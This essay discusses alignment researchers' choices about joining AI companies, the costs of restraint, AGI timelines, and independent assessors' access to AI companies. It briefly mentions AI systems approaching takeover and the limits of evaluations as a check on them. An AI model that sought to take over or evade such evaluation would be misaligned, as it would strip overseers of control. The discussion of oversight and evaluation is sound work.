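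Under Ngo's rules, a researcher who wants the post mainly for influence has a weak case for taking it. The case is fairly good for someone who would do much better work than the next candidate, publish it, and leave if her conditions for staying were no longer met, unless she has reason to think that enough others would refuse the post with her.

Rules like these are hard to apply when a real offer arrives. In 2026 Ngo accepted a job in agent foundations at Resolution. He worried that its plan to automate alignment research would also speed up capabilities. He had shared a document about this during the interviews, but he didn't press the organisation on how it would avoid the problem. Resolution later withdrew the offer over his public political statements. Ngo called it a significant mistake to have accepted without thinking much more carefully about how joining might do harm, something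 he had often warned others about in general terms. A written list of questions to answer before signing anything might have helped him.

### The cost of restraint

Following these rules can hurt an organization, as Kulveit's research group found when it withheld ideas about language models and then struggled to keep staff and raise money. Ngo answered that communities that do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay smaller and lose people who can't bear the sacrifice. He is trying to help a few leaders do much better, which he thinks would make it easier for others to follow. He doesn't expect to change the whole field.

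However, almost anyone can claim to have held back. One commenter pointed out that it is usually impossible to tell people who refused to join an AI company from people who could never have got a job there. Another suggested that researchers could publish a coded fingerprint of each dangerous idea, then reveal the idea once somebody else had found it. This would prove they had written the idea down earlier, but not that they could have made it work, which is most of the difficulty.

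A third proposal was to penalise harm, as a pollution tax does, instead of rewarding restraint. That seems more practical, since harmful projects leave more evidence than abandoned ones. But somebody would still have to decide which projects were harmful, and the alignment community has argued about human feedback for years without agreeing. Kulveit's group has been growing since its funding increased in 2026, so restraint didn't ruin it, though Kulveit still thinks his argument holds.

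Kulveit added that Ngo, like Kokotajlo, gets attention partly because he once worked at the companies. Ngo agreed that this is a reason to be more sceptical of him and his advice. He isn't sure his younger self could have learned the same lessons without seeing prestigious institutions fail from the inside, and without the money he made there. He named Ben Hoffman, an early critic of the community's direction, as someone with the right qualities whom most of the community had overlooked.

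Communities can change some of this by choosing whom to invite and listen to. Oliver Habryka said that in his circle, having worked on capabilities at an AI company counts heavily against a person, and that he would much rather invite someone like Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations. Another commenter suggested that former company researchers begin by giving talks on why they wrongly thought joining was a good idea. Such talks would use the attention these researchers get without making the job look like a good way to get attention.

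One commenter would rather change how the field is organised. Many junior researchers copy what the most respected people do, and nobody at the top wants to direct them. If METR, Redwood, Apollo, MATS and several others merged, one leader could assign people to tasks and decide how hostile to be towards the companies. The commenter wasn't sure this would be better. A merger would reduce blind copying, but everyone would follow the leader's mistakes, and outsiders who already suspect a bid for power would have an obvious person to blame. A merged METR would also find it harder to present itself as an impartial judge of AI companies.

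The benefits of restraint also take time to build. Suppose accepting a powerful job would immediately do five units more good than refusing it, but refusing would build trust worth one unit a year. Refusing is better only if more than five years remain before the critical decisions. Marks hopes that each generation of AI can help researchers make the next one safe. He argues that if this plan has any chance of working, even small improvements to the next model matter a great deal, and a researcher who waits may miss the only opportunity to make them.

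Ngo objects that Marks's plan gives no reliable sign of how close the AI systems are to taking over, so a company can believe the plan is working until it fails. He also thinks that people should panic less about how soon AGI will arrive. His own history of the field shows how deadlines can mislead. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2019 that AGI was about six years away. Leike understood the speed of progress better than almost anyone else there, but his deadline has now passed. Someone who gave up on building trust in 2019 for lack of time would have had at least seven years to build it.

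A short deadline can still be right, and someone with good evidence for one should worry less about their reputation in ten years. They should also choose actions that others can undo if the deadline turns out to be wrong. It is reasonable to hurry to publish a safety technique that every company can use, but not to found another company to build AGI, because its investors and staff will want to continue even if the founders change their minds.

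### Letting outsiders in

Several of these rules depend on outsiders being able to find out what happens inside the companies. Testing a finished model may not be enough because, according to *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, an evaluation that could rule out catastrophic risks would need access to the model's internal workings or its training run. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably achieve a lot more by leaving to work for an independent or government evaluator.

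Even assessors with that much access may have to leave confidential information out of their reports, so the public has to trust them about whatever is missing.

Who lets the assessors in also matters. Government examiners don't need a bank's permission to enter, and their agency can order the bank to change. Assessors who work inside an AI company only because it invited them can't order anything, and they have a reason to soften their criticism if they want to keep their access.

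Even bank examiners can come under pressure. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012. She said it did so because she wouldn't soften a finding about Goldman, which the New York Fed denied. A company's employees may also withhold information from assessors if they fear losing their jobs for talking.

Assessors without formal power can still check whether a company keeps its promises, which would make public cruxes much more useful. If a company promised to stop training when a model reached a certain level, they could report whether the model had reached it and whether training had stopped. A promise to develop AI responsibly would give them little to check. The clearest sign that such an arrangement works would be if invited assessors published a finding that forced a company to postpone a profitable model, and still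 had their access a year later.
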